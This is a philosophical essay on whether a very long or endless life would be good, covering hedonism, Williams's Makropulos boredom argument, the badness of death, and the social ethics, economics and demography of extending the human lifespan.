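Some hedonists accept the result. Nelson thinks that all pleasures count and feel fundamentally alike, so it would be hard for him to treat Haydn's as special. Hedonists can add that our reactions to such cases are unreliable. The oyster would live for longer than all of recorded history, which nobody can picture, and we may be imagining a tedium that it does not feel. This has some force, but most people's preference for Haydn's life doesn't seem to depend on how well they can picture the oyster's.

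Others deny that small pleasures add up without limit. If each century counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, and the oyster gains 10 units in its first century, its total can never exceed 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100, so it never reaches Haydn's. But the same rule would apply to pain. The fiftieth century of a toothache would count for less than one per cent as much as the first, even if it hurt just as much.

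Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures offers another way to limit the oyster's total. If no amount of lower pleasure can equal a higher one, Haydn's life is better however long the oyster lives. But this is hard to reconcile with our judgments about smaller changes. If we made each year of Haydn's life a tenth less pleasant but doubled the number of years, the change would seem to be an improvement. After forty-four such changes, each year would be worth slightly less than one of the oyster's. Anyone who still prefers the original life must either say that at least one of the changes made things worse, even though it doubled the length of the life for a small loss of pleasantness, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

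Saunders argues in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* that Mill did not give higher pleasures absolute priority. On this reading, quality and quantity trade off, as they do when we choose wine, and Saunders thinks this is enough to answer Crisp's case. But if quality only multiplies the value of a pleasure, a long enough oyster life would still overtake Haydn's. Making Haydn's pleasures a hundred times more valuable would only delay this until the oyster had lived 770,000 years.

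Even if we give up hedonism and count Haydn's music, friendships and achievements as good for him in themselves, the difficulty remains as long as we simply add these goods to the total. Suppose they are worth 10,000 units, far more than all his pleasure. His life is then worth 10,770, and the oyster overtakes him after 107,700 years. Bramble, in *Passé Pains*, notes that this is a puzzle for any theory on which pleasure is good in itself. Objective-list theorists also have to give some goods priority over others, or stop adding.

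### Pleasures that only repeat

Bramble claims that merely repeated pleasures are worth nothing in themselves. To support this, he looks at the life as a whole and asks whether it contained any pleasure of a given kind, rather than adding up the value of each pleasure. If it did, that was good for the person, and having exactly the same pleasure again makes no further difference. The pleasures of the oyster and of Porky in his sty therefore stopped adding value long ago. Haydn kept finding new pleasures in music and in people, because knowing one friend does not feel just like knowing another.

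This view seems to undervalue small pleasures. Bramble himself mentions someone who enjoys the same coffee every morning, and someone who passes a gardenia, smells a scent he has enjoyed a hundred times, and is glad to be alive. Bramble replies that many of these pleasures are subtly new, since the coffee may come with a different conversation, and that the identical ones can still be useful because they relax us or keep us going until something new comes along.

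But pleasures stop being useful at the end of a life. Suppose that Colin would enjoy every day of his last year, but only in ways he had before, and that nothing new would come of it. On Bramble's view, he would lose nothing by dying a year early. Choi quotes a question from the philosopher Willem van der Deijl that applies here: if only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, why would only some of them matter? Bramble answers that hedonists don't have to measure a pleasure's value only by its intensity, as long as they respect the experience requirement. That makes his view consistent, but it doesn't explain why Colin's last year, which feels as good as any other, should be worth nothing to him.

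Timmerman and Pereira (2019), in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, ask what Bramble should say about repeated pains, and argue that he faces a dilemma.

Suppose first that repeated pains count but repeated pleasures do not. A woman who has run out of new pleasures could live another century, with 1,000 units of familiar enjoyment and a few familiar headaches that come to 1 unit of pain. Only the headaches would affect how good her life was, so she would do better to die at once unless the century was useful in some other way.

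If repeated pains don't count either, a life of eternal pleasure could turn out no better than a life of eternal suffering. Suppose two immortals both feel, in their first thousand years, every kind of pleasure and pain they are capable of. After that, one feels only familiar bliss and the other only familiar agony. On this view they are equally well off, because their lives contain the same kinds of feeling.

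The second result is worse. Some people already think that pain matters more than pleasure, though few would go as far as the case of the headaches requires. Nobody would be indifferent between the two eternities. Yet Bramble has since extended his view to pains, arguing that people often stop minding routine ones, such as those of giving blood, and are right to. He thinks that when long suffering seems worse than short suffering, it is because we imagine it changing, for instance by bringing despair. But we can suppose that the second immortal forgets everything each night, so that no despair builds up and every day of agony feels exactly like the first. Even then, it is very hard to believe that another day of agony does him no harm.

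Bramble could say instead that repeated feelings still count, but for less. Eternal agony would then be worse than eternal bliss. But if the value of repetition shrank so fast that the oyster's life never became as good as Haydn's, a day of torture late in a long life would hardly matter. If it shrank more slowly, the oyster's life would eventually be better than Haydn's.

### A hundred more years

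Suppose a treatment adds a hundred healthy years to a person's life, each worth 5 units. Priya is thirty and would otherwise die at ninety. Walter is ninety and would otherwise die tomorrow. How much would each gain?

On the simple sum, both gain 500 units. Walter's long life so far, and whether he enjoyed it, make no difference, because the deprivation account requires no relation between how bad a death is and how good the earlier life was, as Bradley (2020) observes in *How Bad Is Death?*. The account also explains why people usually think a death at thirty is worse than one at ninety, since a thirty-year-old normally has more to lose. Even if both had taken the treatment, Priya would lose 160 years by dying tomorrow and Walter would lose 100.

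On Bramble's view, the century is worth only as much as the new pleasures it brings. Priya and Walter would both begin it at ninety, so neither would gain more from it unless one had more new pleasures left to try. If neither had any left, the century would add nothing in itself, however much they enjoyed it.

Other philosophers think that the order of events matters. Imagine two lives of eighty years. In one, well-being rises steadily from 1 unit a year to 9, and in the other it falls steadily from 9 to 1. Both lives total 400 units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Velleman (1991) is among those who have discussed the claim that the improving life is better. Hedonists may suspect that we are counting some feelings twice. People whose lives are improving can look forward to more, while people in decline may dwell on what they have lost, but these pleasures and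 pains are already in the totals. Many people still prefer the improving life when they try to allow for this.

If the shape of a life matters, Priya may gain more from the treatment than Walter. She has sixty years to prepare for the extra century, and could train for a second career or put off her most ambitious work so that her life keeps improving for longer. Walter has lived as if he would die at about ninety. If his last years have been his best, at 9 units a year, a century at 5 units a year would add a long decline to a life that had steadily improved. But it would be absurd to advise him to die tomorrow to protect that shape. Shape may help us choose between lives with similar totals, but it seems to matter too little to outweigh a hundred good years.

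McMahan also adjusts the calculation for how closely a person is connected to her future self by such things as memory, intention and character. One reason to do so is that many people think it is worse to die at twenty than as a newborn. Without the adjustment, at 5 units a year, a baby who would have lived to eighty loses 400 units, while a twenty-year-old who would have lived to the same age loses only 300. Bradley accepts that dying in infancy is usually worse than dying later. But the baby has no plans for the life it loses, and would remember nothing of its first weeks. If we count future goods for less when the psychological connection is weak, the baby's loss may be smaller than the twenty-year-old's.

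For an adult, we could write the weighted loss as

L = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + …,

where vₙ is the value of the nth future year and cₙ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the person is now connected to herself in that year. Suppose that the weight is 1 for the next sixty years, ½ for the sixty after that, and ¼ for the sixty after those. Walter's extra century starts now, so it is worth (60 × 5 × 1) + (40 × 5 × ½) = 400 units to him. Priya's starts in sixty years, so it is worth (60 × 5 × ½) + (40 × 5 × ¼) = 200 to her. The weights are invented, but any weights that fall with time will favour Walter.

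The century's value to Priya would change as she aged. At ninety she would be in Walter's position, and the same century would be worth 400 to her. If the treatment worked only on young people, she would have to decide at thirty, when she cared least about the result. The weighting may describe her present concern accurately and still be a poor guide to that decision. Parents don't think schooling matters less because it will turn a child into an adult with different interests, and Priya has a similar reason not to discount the old woman she will become. If she had to give up little for the treatment, she would be wise to take it.

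## Would a very long life become tedious or lose its meaning?

If Priya enjoyed her extra century, she would probably want another. Suppose she could renew the treatment every hundred years for as long as she liked. Philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey were almost evenly divided over whether to choose immortality. The best-known reason for refusing, from a 1973 essay by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, is that she would eventually become bored.

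### The Makropulos case

Williams called the essay "The Makropulos Case", after a play by Karel Čapek that Leoš Janáček turned into an opera. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, is the daughter of a sixteenth-century court physician who tried out an elixir of life on her. A dose lasts three hundred years. She is now 342 and bored, cold and indifferent to everything. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula despite the protests of some older men.

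Williams thought anyone who lived long enough would end up like Elina, because they would run out of *categorical desires*, which give a person a reason to go on living. Ruth's desire to prove her theorem is categorical, since she wants to stay alive to prove it. Her desire for a warm room in old age is *conditional*, since she wants the room if she is alive but wouldn't stay alive to have it. Most people have many categorical desires, so they can lose one without losing their reason to live. Williams doubted that a bare desire to stay alive would be enough, because someone who seriously wonders whether to go on living needs something to live for.

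His argument runs roughly as follows, with some steps taken from the reconstruction by Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*.

1. A person has a reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires.
2. Each categorical desire runs out in a finite time, because she fulfils it or loses interest in it.
3. Someone with a particular character can acquire only a finite number of categorical desires.
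4. So if she lives long enough and keeps her character, she will have no reason to go on.
5. If her character changes enough to give her new desires, the person who has them may not be her, or may care about nothing that she cares about now.
6. So she has no good reason to want to live for ever.

Although the world offers endless things to do, Gorman defends the third step on Williams's behalf by arguing that people can't take an interest in something just because they need an interest. If Elina chose beekeeping from a list of hobbies to fend off boredom, it would not give her a reason to live. A real interest has to develop from what a person already cares about, and after enough centuries a person may stop developing new ones.

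Williams also thought that death is bad for people who still have categorical desires. He concluded that death "tends to be either too early or too late".

### Pleasures that come back

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 by distinguishing two kinds of pleasure. Some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone afraid of heights might climb a tower once to prove she can, and never want to do it again. Others are repeatable, such as those of food, music and sex. The philosopher Corliss Lamont, for example, still loved drinking water even after sixty-two years of it. According to the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer thinks repeatable pleasures could go on for ever if people spaced them out and didn't repeat them mechanically.

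Water is an awkward example because the desire to quench thirst is conditional, and nobody stays alive in order to drink. But people look forward to pleasures, and someone wondering whether to go on living might reasonably count the music she would hear next year as a reason to. She has to ask whether her desire for the music is categorical only if she already accepts the first step of Williams's argument.

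Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, add desires that aren't about one's own experiences, such as Vera's desire to cure diseases as new viruses keep appearing. Someone who set out to read every interesting novel would finish the list and find that people had written many more. They suspect that Williams's supporters think of life as a library with a fixed stock of books. Shelly Kagan, for example, imagines an immortal mathematician who meets an unsolved problem after a million years and thinks "so what?". Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer answer that we don't value art, friendship or love only for the information we get from them. It would be odd, they say, to claim that you had already had many friends and so had nothing more to get out of friendship.

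Gorman thinks the library is a good comparison after all, because boredom is a response to a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure. Suppose someone wants to master every musical instrument, and people keep inventing new ones. A guitar with twice as many strings might be an interesting challenge, but a trumpet with a slightly longer bell would not be. In the same way, each person's library holds only the books that could interest her, even though the world may contain infinitely many.

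Beglin (2017), in *Should I Choose to Never Die?*, argues that Williams's real worry was losing the ability to care about things. Elina's trouble is her relation to the world, and it could persist even if she were surrounded by things she knew were worth doing. That is a fair account of her condition, which resembles depression more than having nothing to do. But it makes the inevitability of boredom harder to prove, because we need a reason other than a shortage of worthwhile things to think that everyone would stop caring about them.

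### Changing without disappearing

Priya could avoid running out of interests by changing. In his fifth step, Williams treats this as a threat to her survival, but people change a great deal even in ordinary lives. A woman of sixty may share hardly any desires with the girl she was at ten, and we don't conclude that the girl has died. Aaron Smuts argues that an immortal could likewise have overlapping desires, taking up new ones as old ones fade.

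This is a good answer to the claim that Priya would cease to exist, but it doesn't settle whether she has any reason now to care about someone so different. Williams allowed that a person might recover an interest in a remote future if someone filled in the changes leading to it. At thirty, Priya may feel nothing for a woman of nine hundred who breeds orchids and has forgotten her first family. She might feel more if she could follow the steps from one life to the other, as parents can imagine a baby becoming an engineer.

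McMahan's adjustment for psychological connection gives an idea of how much might be at stake. If Priya's concern for her future self keeps halving every sixty years, an endless life at 5 units a year is worth

300 + 150 + 75 + … = 600 units

to her now, and the next 180 years account for 525 of them. On these invented figures, she has strong reasons to want the next two centuries and very weak ones to want eternity. She can accept Williams's doubts about living for ever and still want to live far longer than anyone has.

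Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, argues that keeping the same character also has a danger, drawing on a passage of Williams's essay that most critics overlook. Williams says that if Elina's experiences are very varied while her character stays fixed, they must happen to her without really affecting her. Behrendt compares her to older people who complain that everything is getting worse, from grammar to architecture. They aren't bored, since they still care about printed books or small-town life, but they withdraw from a world that is replacing these things.

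Suppose Priya loves singing in choirs, but by the time she is four hundred nobody else wants to sing in one. She still wants to sing as much as ever, so Fischer's point that some pleasures can be repeated without becoming boring doesn't help her. She needs other people who share her interests, or enough flexibility to acquire some of theirs. Both seem possible. Many people of eighty enjoy things that did not exist when they were young, though centuries of change would require much more flexibility.

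### Who would be bored?

Gorman concludes, less strongly than Williams, that whether an endless life would become intolerable depends on the person's psychology. The boredom that matters is *overall* and *insurmountable*, meaning that the person correctly believes nothing will ever hold her interest again. A mathematician who can't look at another equation after seven hours isn't bored in either way, since she could do something else and will probably enjoy mathematics again tomorrow.

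Some desires might never run out. A painter who wants to paint her best picture yet can want the same thing again once she succeeds. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will find that other people's needs keep changing. Gorman thinks desires like these could keep a person interested forever, which would make the second step of Williams's argument false for some people.

Forgetting might help too. After a thousand years away from the piano, Priya could learn to play it again with fresh enthusiasm. But she may remember precisely the things that bored her. And if she is intelligent, she will suspect that she has already mastered and tired of most of what she enjoys. Some people would find that thought crushing, and others wouldn't mind.

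According to Gorman, no one has good reason to bet on being able to enjoy eternity, because finding out would require living much longer than anyone can. Beglin thinks that, for this reason, we should give up our mortality only if becoming bored is "unthinkable" for us, meaning that we can't take the possibility seriously. Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, reads Williams in a similar way. On his reading, Williams needs to show only that running out of things to live for is not unthinkable and that anyone to whom it happens will have died too late, not that it will happen to everyone. Fischer's examples of lasting interests would then fail to answer Williams, since they show only that boredom is avoidable.

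Hauskeller's reading makes the argument harder to refute but its conclusion weaker. It is conceivable that Colin will lose all interest in life at sixty, but nobody would advise him to hope for death at fifty-nine. The risk of dying too late has to be weighed against the risk of dying too early, and how they compare depends on whether Priya could stop.

### With and without a way out

Someone who could *never* die would face the worst form of the risk. Gorman gives permanent boredom a value of −∞ and permanent engagement a value of +∞. If p is the chance of boredom, and is neither 0 nor 1, the expected value of becoming immortal is

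p(−∞) + (1 − p)(+∞),

which is undefined. The usual method of weighing risks therefore gives no answer, even if the chance of boredom is one in a million. Gorman advises great caution, which seems right about a choice that nobody could ever reverse.

Nobody is likely to live forever. Alexandre Erler pointed out on an Oxford ethics blog in 2010 that the universe may eventually collapse or become too cold for life. *Technology Defeating Death* (Chiodo, 2026) describes how Western researchers increasingly treat ageing and death as engineering problems instead of metaphysical ones. But people freed from ageing and disease could still die in car crashes and falls. Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer call this condition *medical immortality*, and they cite the longevity researcher Steven Austad's estimate that people in it would live for 5,775 years on average. If the risk of a fatal accident stayed constant,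 the chance of surviving another thousand years would be e^(−1000/5775), or about 84%, and the chance of surviving another ten thousand would be about 18%.

People with medical immortality could also choose to die, as Elina does. Suppose that Priya enjoys life at 5 units a year until she is three hundred, then spends twenty years in misery at −5 before she decides to stop. Her total is 1,500 − 100 = 1,400 units, compared with 450 if she had died at ninety. Dying at three hundred would have been better for her, but dying at ninety would have been much worse. The misery would have to last for 210 years to cancel what she gained by living past ninety.

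The calculation assumes that she would manage to stop. Elina only has to decline another dose, whereas someone who had taken a single permanent treatment would have to end her own life, which is far harder. People can also go on living for years out of fear, or for the sake of those who would miss them. Erler suggests that anyone who values a limit could publicly declare in advance that they will refuse further treatment, which would make it embarrassing to change their mind. A treatment that Priya must renew every century would also make it easier to stop, and at 190 she would know much better than at thirty how easily she tired of things. Gorman's warning about betting on one's own psychology therefore applies mainly to people who have to commit to the whole extension at once.

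Even with the option of ending it, a life of several centuries might be too long. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose criticisms IEET sets out, observes that Williams's argument applies as much to a very long life as to an endless one. Elina was only 342 when she grew weary of life. But she is a character in a play, so we have no evidence that her weariness at that age is typical. *Life Extension and the Badness of Death* (Mosakas, 2025) surveys the deprivation account's case for longer life and its limits. That case depends on how good the extra years would be, and nobody has yet experienced a fourth century of life.

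### Does time have to be short?

Another argument against immortality is that even if Priya never got bored and still cared about many things, she might feel no need to act on them because there would always be time. The philosopher Todd May, who had wanted to be a novelist, points out that if he were immortal he could be a philosopher first and a novelist later. He would avoid one of the great regrets of mortal life, but he thinks his choices and friendships would matter less.

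Scheffler develops this thought into a theory of valuing. To value something is partly to give it priority, and we need priorities because we can't do everything before we die. *The Legacy Paradox*, published by the John Templeton Foundation, compares this with John Rawls's view that questions of justice arise only when goods are moderately scarce. People with unlimited time would not need to decide what was worth doing, just as people with unlimited goods would not need to share them fairly. Scheffler also thinks that much of what we value depends on danger and loss, and on passing through the stages of life in order. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he argues that although it is reasonable to fear death, we need to die if we are to stay confident that our activities are valuable. He adds that this confidence depends much more on other people surviving us than on our own survival.

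A thousand-year life is finite, so it still has the limit that Scheffler's argument depends on. Priya could fit in about twenty-four careers of forty years each, but she would still have to leave out most of what she might have done. Scheffler could reply that a thousand years is too long for time to be *moderately* scarce, but he would then need to explain why eighty years is about right. People in rich countries live much longer than their ancestors did 150 years ago and don't seem to have lost their sense of urgency.

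Scheffler is right that people who could have everything would have no need to choose, but endless time would not give them everything, because opportunities can be scarce even when time isn't. Someone who could never die would still have to visit the pyramids before they crumbled, and could see her daughter's first steps only once. A rival might prove Ruth's theorem before she does. If Vera put off her work for a century, children would die in the meantime. And someone in agony wants relief now, however many years she has left.

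A more modest worry, that a very long life would lose one kind of meaning, is harder to dismiss. In *Immortality, Boredom, and Standing for Something*, Beglin argues that a mortal life can *stand for* something because a person gives it to one cause and not to others. If I have six hundred "close" friends, you may doubt that I am close to you, and commitments might likewise mean less as they multiply. Ruth's forty years on her theorem are half of an eighty-year life but only 4% of a thousand-year one. Beglin accepts that immortals might find other kinds of meaning, and doubts only that people like us should be eager to trade our kind for theirs. Someone who wanted her long life to stand for one thing could still give most of it to that thing, though she would have to keep choosing it for centuries.

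In *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, a 2001 essay in First Things, the American bioethicist Leon Kass argues that knowing our time is limited makes us creative and morally serious, and that love and virtue also depend on our mortality. *Indefinite Longevity (or the Dilemma of Vampires)*, also in First Things, gives the Greek gods as an example of immortals whose lives we must regard as not worth living, but questions whether human beings could be expected to *choose* death for the sake of love and virtue.

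The gods are a poor guide to a thousand-year life because they cannot die. If Priya ran into a burning house at the age of a hundred, she would be risking nine hundred years of life, far more than we would. Perhaps few people would be that brave, and a society of very cautious people would lose something Kass values. But virtue would still be possible, including kindness and honesty, which seldom involve any risk of death. Love doesn't seem to depend on the prospect of death either. Parents worry that their children might die, but they also love them when the children are laughing at breakfast and nobody is thinking about death. Erler suspects that most people enjoy life more when they forget they are mortal, and notes that children, who rarely think about death, find it easiest to marvel at simple things.

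### A thousand years for Priya

Population and fairness aside, a hedonist should say that Priya should want to live for a thousand years, as long as she can expect more pleasure than pain and can stop living if she turns out to be wrong. To a hedonist, categorical desires matter only through their effects on how Priya feels. If she had none but enjoyed every breakfast and every swim, her life would still be going well by a hedonist's standard. Hedonists who agree with Bramble about repeated pleasures would say that further pleasure stopped making her life better once she had nothing new to enjoy.

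Most hedonists also have to accept an unattractive way of preventing boredom. Williams remarked that we could keep an immortal man content by removing whatever in his mind reminded him of other times and other possibilities. If this left him with more pleasure, these hedonists would have to call it an improvement.

An objective-list theorist can object that such a man would lose knowledge, and perhaps friends he could no longer remember. On this view Priya has more reasons to want the thousand years, because she could understand more, finish projects that take centuries and have longer friendships than anyone has today. These goods might continue even if she became bored, just as Ruth's success may have benefited Ruth without giving her pleasure. But a theorist who accepts the resonance constraint will doubt that they do Priya much good once she has stopped caring about them. That theorist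 should take Elina's condition very seriously, because it could make most of the list worthless to her.

Theorists of meaning have less reason to care about length itself, since Sisyphus has endless time but no meaning. For Wolf, the extra centuries would add meaning only while Priya was engaged in something that she loved and that deserved her love. On Smuts's account, she could gain meaning even when bored, as long as she was still doing good. A narrative theorist might worry that twenty-four careers would make twenty-four short stories instead of one long one, although later careers could build on earlier ones. All these theorists can recommend the treatment to someone like Vera, who will have new diseases to work on. If Priya reaches six hundred and no longer cares about anything, then on Wolf's theory she has no reason to renew the treatment for the sake of meaning, even if she is still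 comfortable.

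## Should societies try to extend the human lifespan?

Living a thousand years might be good for Priya but a bad goal for her society. She would have room, a job and perhaps power that would otherwise go to other people. Whether societies should try to slow ageing depends partly on what those people would lose and partly on how much longer anyone could live.

### How long could people live?

Longevity therapies that slow human ageing are "yet to appear", as Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) write in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*. Some drugs work in animals. Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, report that rapamycin has given mice about 25% more healthy life. They also report that US regulators have approved a first trial of a drug aimed at ageing itself, the diabetes medicine metformin. Such a trial could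 show within a few years whether a drug delays the diseases of old age, but not whether it adds decades to life.

Life expectancy is rising more slowly than it used to. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the longest-lived countries rose by about 0.46 years with each successive birth year. For people born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast gains 37% to 52% smaller, with no birth year reaching an average lifespan of 100. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown comes from smaller reductions in deaths before the age of five, because so few of these deaths are left to prevent. This does not prove that old people can't live longer, but large gains will have to come from reducing deaths in old age.

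In *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025) estimate the age at which death rates in different populations converge. In industrialised countries it is between 95 and 100, the same as in estimates from more than thirty years ago. Medicine seems to have helped more people reach old age without much changing how they age. A more hopeful study from January 2026, *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, reports that life expectancy is still rising in places such as Switzerland and northern Italy, and that people have repeatedly outlived the limits experts set for them.

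Efimov and colleagues modelled how long people would live if medicine reversed every ageing process except somatic mutations, the errors that build up in the DNA of the body's cells. If everyone kept the death rate of a 30-year-old in Switzerland, half would live more than 1,759 years. Mutations reduce that median to between 146 and 194 years, mainly because neurons and heart muscle cells do not divide to replace the ones that die. The model relies on uncertain estimates of how often a mutation kills a cell. If the model is roughly right, Priya's extra century is far more plausible than her thousand years.

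### The dragon and the cure

In Nick Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), a dragon that stands for ageing demands thousands of people to eat every day. The king builds railways to deliver them efficiently, and wise men say the dragon is part of the natural order. When engineers work out how to build a missile that can pierce its scales, others argue, as Leon Kass does about mortality, that people are better off with limited lives. The missile kills the dragon, and the king grieves for everyone who would have lived if he had started sooner. In Public Ethics Radio's *Larry Temkin on Extending Human Lifespans* (2008), the host cites the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey's estimate that ageing kills about 100,000 people a day.

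The fable is a good answer to people who accept ageing only because they are used to it, but a weaker one to those who worry about room for the young, because nobody in the story needs the places the dragon's victims leave.

Kuruc and Manley offer a thought experiment that, like De Brigard's reversed experience machine, tests for status quo bias. Suppose that humans had evolved to stay healthy until 90, and a new virus threatened to start their decline at 70. People would try very hard to find a cure, and nobody would welcome the virus for making room for younger people. One could reply that people in that world would already have careers and pensions suited to longer lives, while we would have to change ours. But we would have to change them only once, and every later generation would have the extra twenty years.

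*Intimations of Immortality* (Harris, 2002) argues that saving a life is just postponing a death. If so, we need a special reason to save people at forty but not at ninety when both would enjoy more good years. Harris also doubts that societies will ever face a simple choice about immortality. They will decide whether to treat heart disease, cancer and dementia, and longer life will be a side effect. It is hard to imagine a doctor refusing to save a woman of fifty because the only cure would let her live to 200.

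This is a strong argument against refusing a cure on the grounds that it extends life, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on finding one. In 2022 the US National Institutes of Health gave $390 million of its $45 billion budget to its division for the biology of ageing. To know whether that was too little, we need some idea of what slower ageing would be worth.

### What twenty more years would be worth

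Kuruc and Manley imagine a treatment that delays decline by twenty years, so that people live to 100 instead of 80. If everyone took it, the population would eventually be about 25% larger. If people also worked for sixty years instead of forty, the workforce would be 50% larger. Kuruc and Manley assume that machines and buildings increase in proportion to the workforce, and that doubling all three doubles output. Income per person would then be 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2 times as high, a gain of 20% rather than the 25% they report.

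Kuruc and Manley add a second gain because more people have more ideas and can share fixed costs, such as the cost of a road. Part of their evidence is a study of Germans whom the Allies resettled almost at random after the Second World War. For each 1% that a place's population grew, income per person there rose by 0.5% to 0.7%. Using the lower figure, a 50% larger workforce would raise income by 25%. The two gains together multiply income by 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5, so their total of about 50% still holds despite the slip. They also cite an estimate as low as 0.3%, which would reduce the total gain to 38%.

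The extra years are also valuable in themselves. Health economists measure such benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), weighting each year of life by how healthy it is. Kuruc and Manley say a healthy year is usually valued at $100,000 to $150,000 in the United States, which makes twenty of them worth $2 million to $3 million per person. They conclude that the treatment would be about as good as doubling everyone's income.

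Much of the gain in income depends on people working for 60% of their lives instead of half. If they worked for fifty years out of a hundred, the workforce and the population would grow equally, so the first gain would vanish and the second would halve. The American philosopher Larry Temkin told Public Ethics Radio that after 27 years of work he was looking forward to retirement. A hedonist would want to know how much people enjoyed the extra decades of work before counting the income as a benefit. The value of the extra years themselves is more certain and may justify research even if success is unlikely. Singer (2012), in *Do we really want to live to be 1000 years*, thought that even a small chance of success made research on ageing a better bet than some better-funded areas of medicine.

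### Replacing the old with the young

Peter Singer had earlier argued against developing an anti-ageing drug, as the philosopher Russell Blackford describes in a post for IEET (2009). Singer imagined a drug that slows ageing from middle age, so that people live to about 150 instead of 75. Their later years are well worth living, but slightly less happy than their earlier ones, because their health is not quite as good and life has lost some of its freshness. Resources are limited, so only half as many people can be born.

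Suppose each of a person's first 75 years is worth 5 units and each of the next 75 is worth 4. The table shows what happens to one place in the world over 150 years.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| People who live | 2 | 1 |
| Value of each life | 375 | 675 |
| Total value | 750 | 675 |
| Average value of a year | 5 | 4.5 |

Singer concluded that we should not develop the drug, because total happiness would be lower. Blackford replies that a benevolent person would want whichever people come to exist to have the best possible lives, and each life is much better with the drug. On its own, this attractive idea would favour a world with one blissful inhabitant over a world of billions who were almost as happy. Blackford can avoid this result only because he thinks other values matter too.

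Walker, in *Universal Superlongevity*, rejects Singer's premise and expects very long lives to bring more happiness and achievement. The premise matters because, as *Is death bad?* (2018) points out, longer lives could make the world worse without making anyone miserable, if the old merely enjoyed life less than the children who would have replaced them.

If the later years are as good as the earlier ones, a hedonist who cares only about total pleasure should be indifferent between one life of 800 years and ten lives of 80. At 5 units of pleasure a year, both come to 4,000. This hedonist takes an *impersonal view*, which counts the lives of people whose existence depends on what we choose. A *person-affecting view* counts only people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. Suppose Priya is alive now and could live for either 80 years or 800, but if she lives for 800, nine other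 people will never be born. She gains 3,600 units by living longer, and on the person-affecting view nobody loses anything.

Small changes to the example would end the total hedonist's indifference. If every life ends with five years of illness worth nothing, the single long life is worth 3,975 units and the ten short ones 3,750. The short lives also bring more grief, because there are more deaths. But Bramble's view that merely repeated pleasures add nothing favours the ten short lives, since ten people can each fall in love for the first time.

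The person-affecting view gives a strong reason to treat Priya and Walter, but it doesn't help much in choosing between long and short lives for people in 2500, because different people would exist in each case. Another reason to prefer fewer, longer lives, given in Singer's 2012 article, is that only people who are born can know what they lose by dying. But someone who dies unexpectedly in her sleep never knows what she has lost, and her death still seems bad for her. A hedonist can give weight to the fear of death, though that is only one part of what long-lived people would feel.

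### One population or many generations

Harris asks whether it matters morally if the same few billion people live indefinitely or if successive generations of a few billion replace one another. In *Is Living Longer Living Better?*, Temkin (2008) says that it does. He thinks living longer might be better for each of us, and for all of us collectively, but he is "pretty sure" that it wouldn't make a better world. He recommends continued reproduction over immortality. He believes that much of the value of human life lies in the love between parents and children, which would largely disappear if births had to stop.

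Longer lives could be better for each of us without being better overall, because "each of us" leaves out the later generations who would never exist. A total hedonist could agree with Temkin if those generations would have enjoyed life more than people who were ten thousand years old.

Temkin's objection is much stronger against endless lives than against long ones. In a population of constant size, each couple has about two children however long people live. If people lived for 800 years instead of 80, raising children for twenty years would take up 2.5% of a life instead of 25%, and only about 2% of the population would be under eighteen. Many people would regret having so few children around, but parents could know their children as adults for more than seven centuries.

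### Would the world be too crowded?

Reaching a constant population could be difficult, because people would stop dying at the usual age long before births had adjusted. But the problem looks manageable for a gain of twenty years. Kuruc and Manley use the United Nations projections of 2022, in which the world's population peaks at about 10.4 billion in 2086 and then declines. They estimate that if everyone took a treatment in 2050 that added twenty years to their lives, the peak would come around 2100 instead.

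The eventual size of a stable population is the number of births a year multiplied by the length of a life. If people lived for a thousand years and births stayed at roughly the present 130 million a year, the population would eventually reach about 130 billion.

| Length of life | Eventual population |
|---|---|
| 80 years | 10.4 billion |
| 100 years | 13 billion |
| 1,000 years | 130 billion |

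If people lived for a thousand years, births would have to fall to about 10 million a year to keep the population at 10.4 billion. Societies would have time to adjust, since even if nobody died, 130 million births a year would add only 1.3 billion people a decade. If each couple in a generation of N people had one child, and their descendants did the same, the population could never exceed N + N/2 + N/4 + … = 2N, even if nobody ever died.

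Temkin fears that limiting births would require an enormous global bureaucracy. Harris suggests limiting only people who choose life-extending treatment, for instance with a large "immortality tax" or a one-child rule. Such rules would be easier to enforce than a limit on everyone, but not by much if nearly everybody wanted the treatment. An article on the World Economic Forum's website (2018) concedes that limits on births would be very hard on people, but argues that denying them longer lives would be at least as hard.

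Kuruc and Manley would welcome a larger population because they think human ingenuity more than makes up for scarce resources. They also expect countries to be close to carbon neutral by the time the treatment much affects population, in the 2070s at the earliest. If countries miss that target, the extra people will add to global warming. Crowding is therefore a weak reason to reject twenty more years of life, but anyone who wants people to live for a thousand years has to explain how births would fall.

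### Who would get the treatment?

The first treatments would probably be expensive. Harris expects "parallel populations" of mortals and immortals, both within rich countries and between rich and poor ones. The philosopher John Davis, whom the John Templeton Foundation quotes, calls unequal access "a very serious problem" but thinks governments could solve it. The World Economic Forum article similarly argues that justice requires a society to subsidise the treatment as far as it can afford to, but not to ban it because some people would have to go without. Harris gives the example of twin sisters who both have cancer, only one of whom has a curable form. Refusing to treat her would not help her sister.

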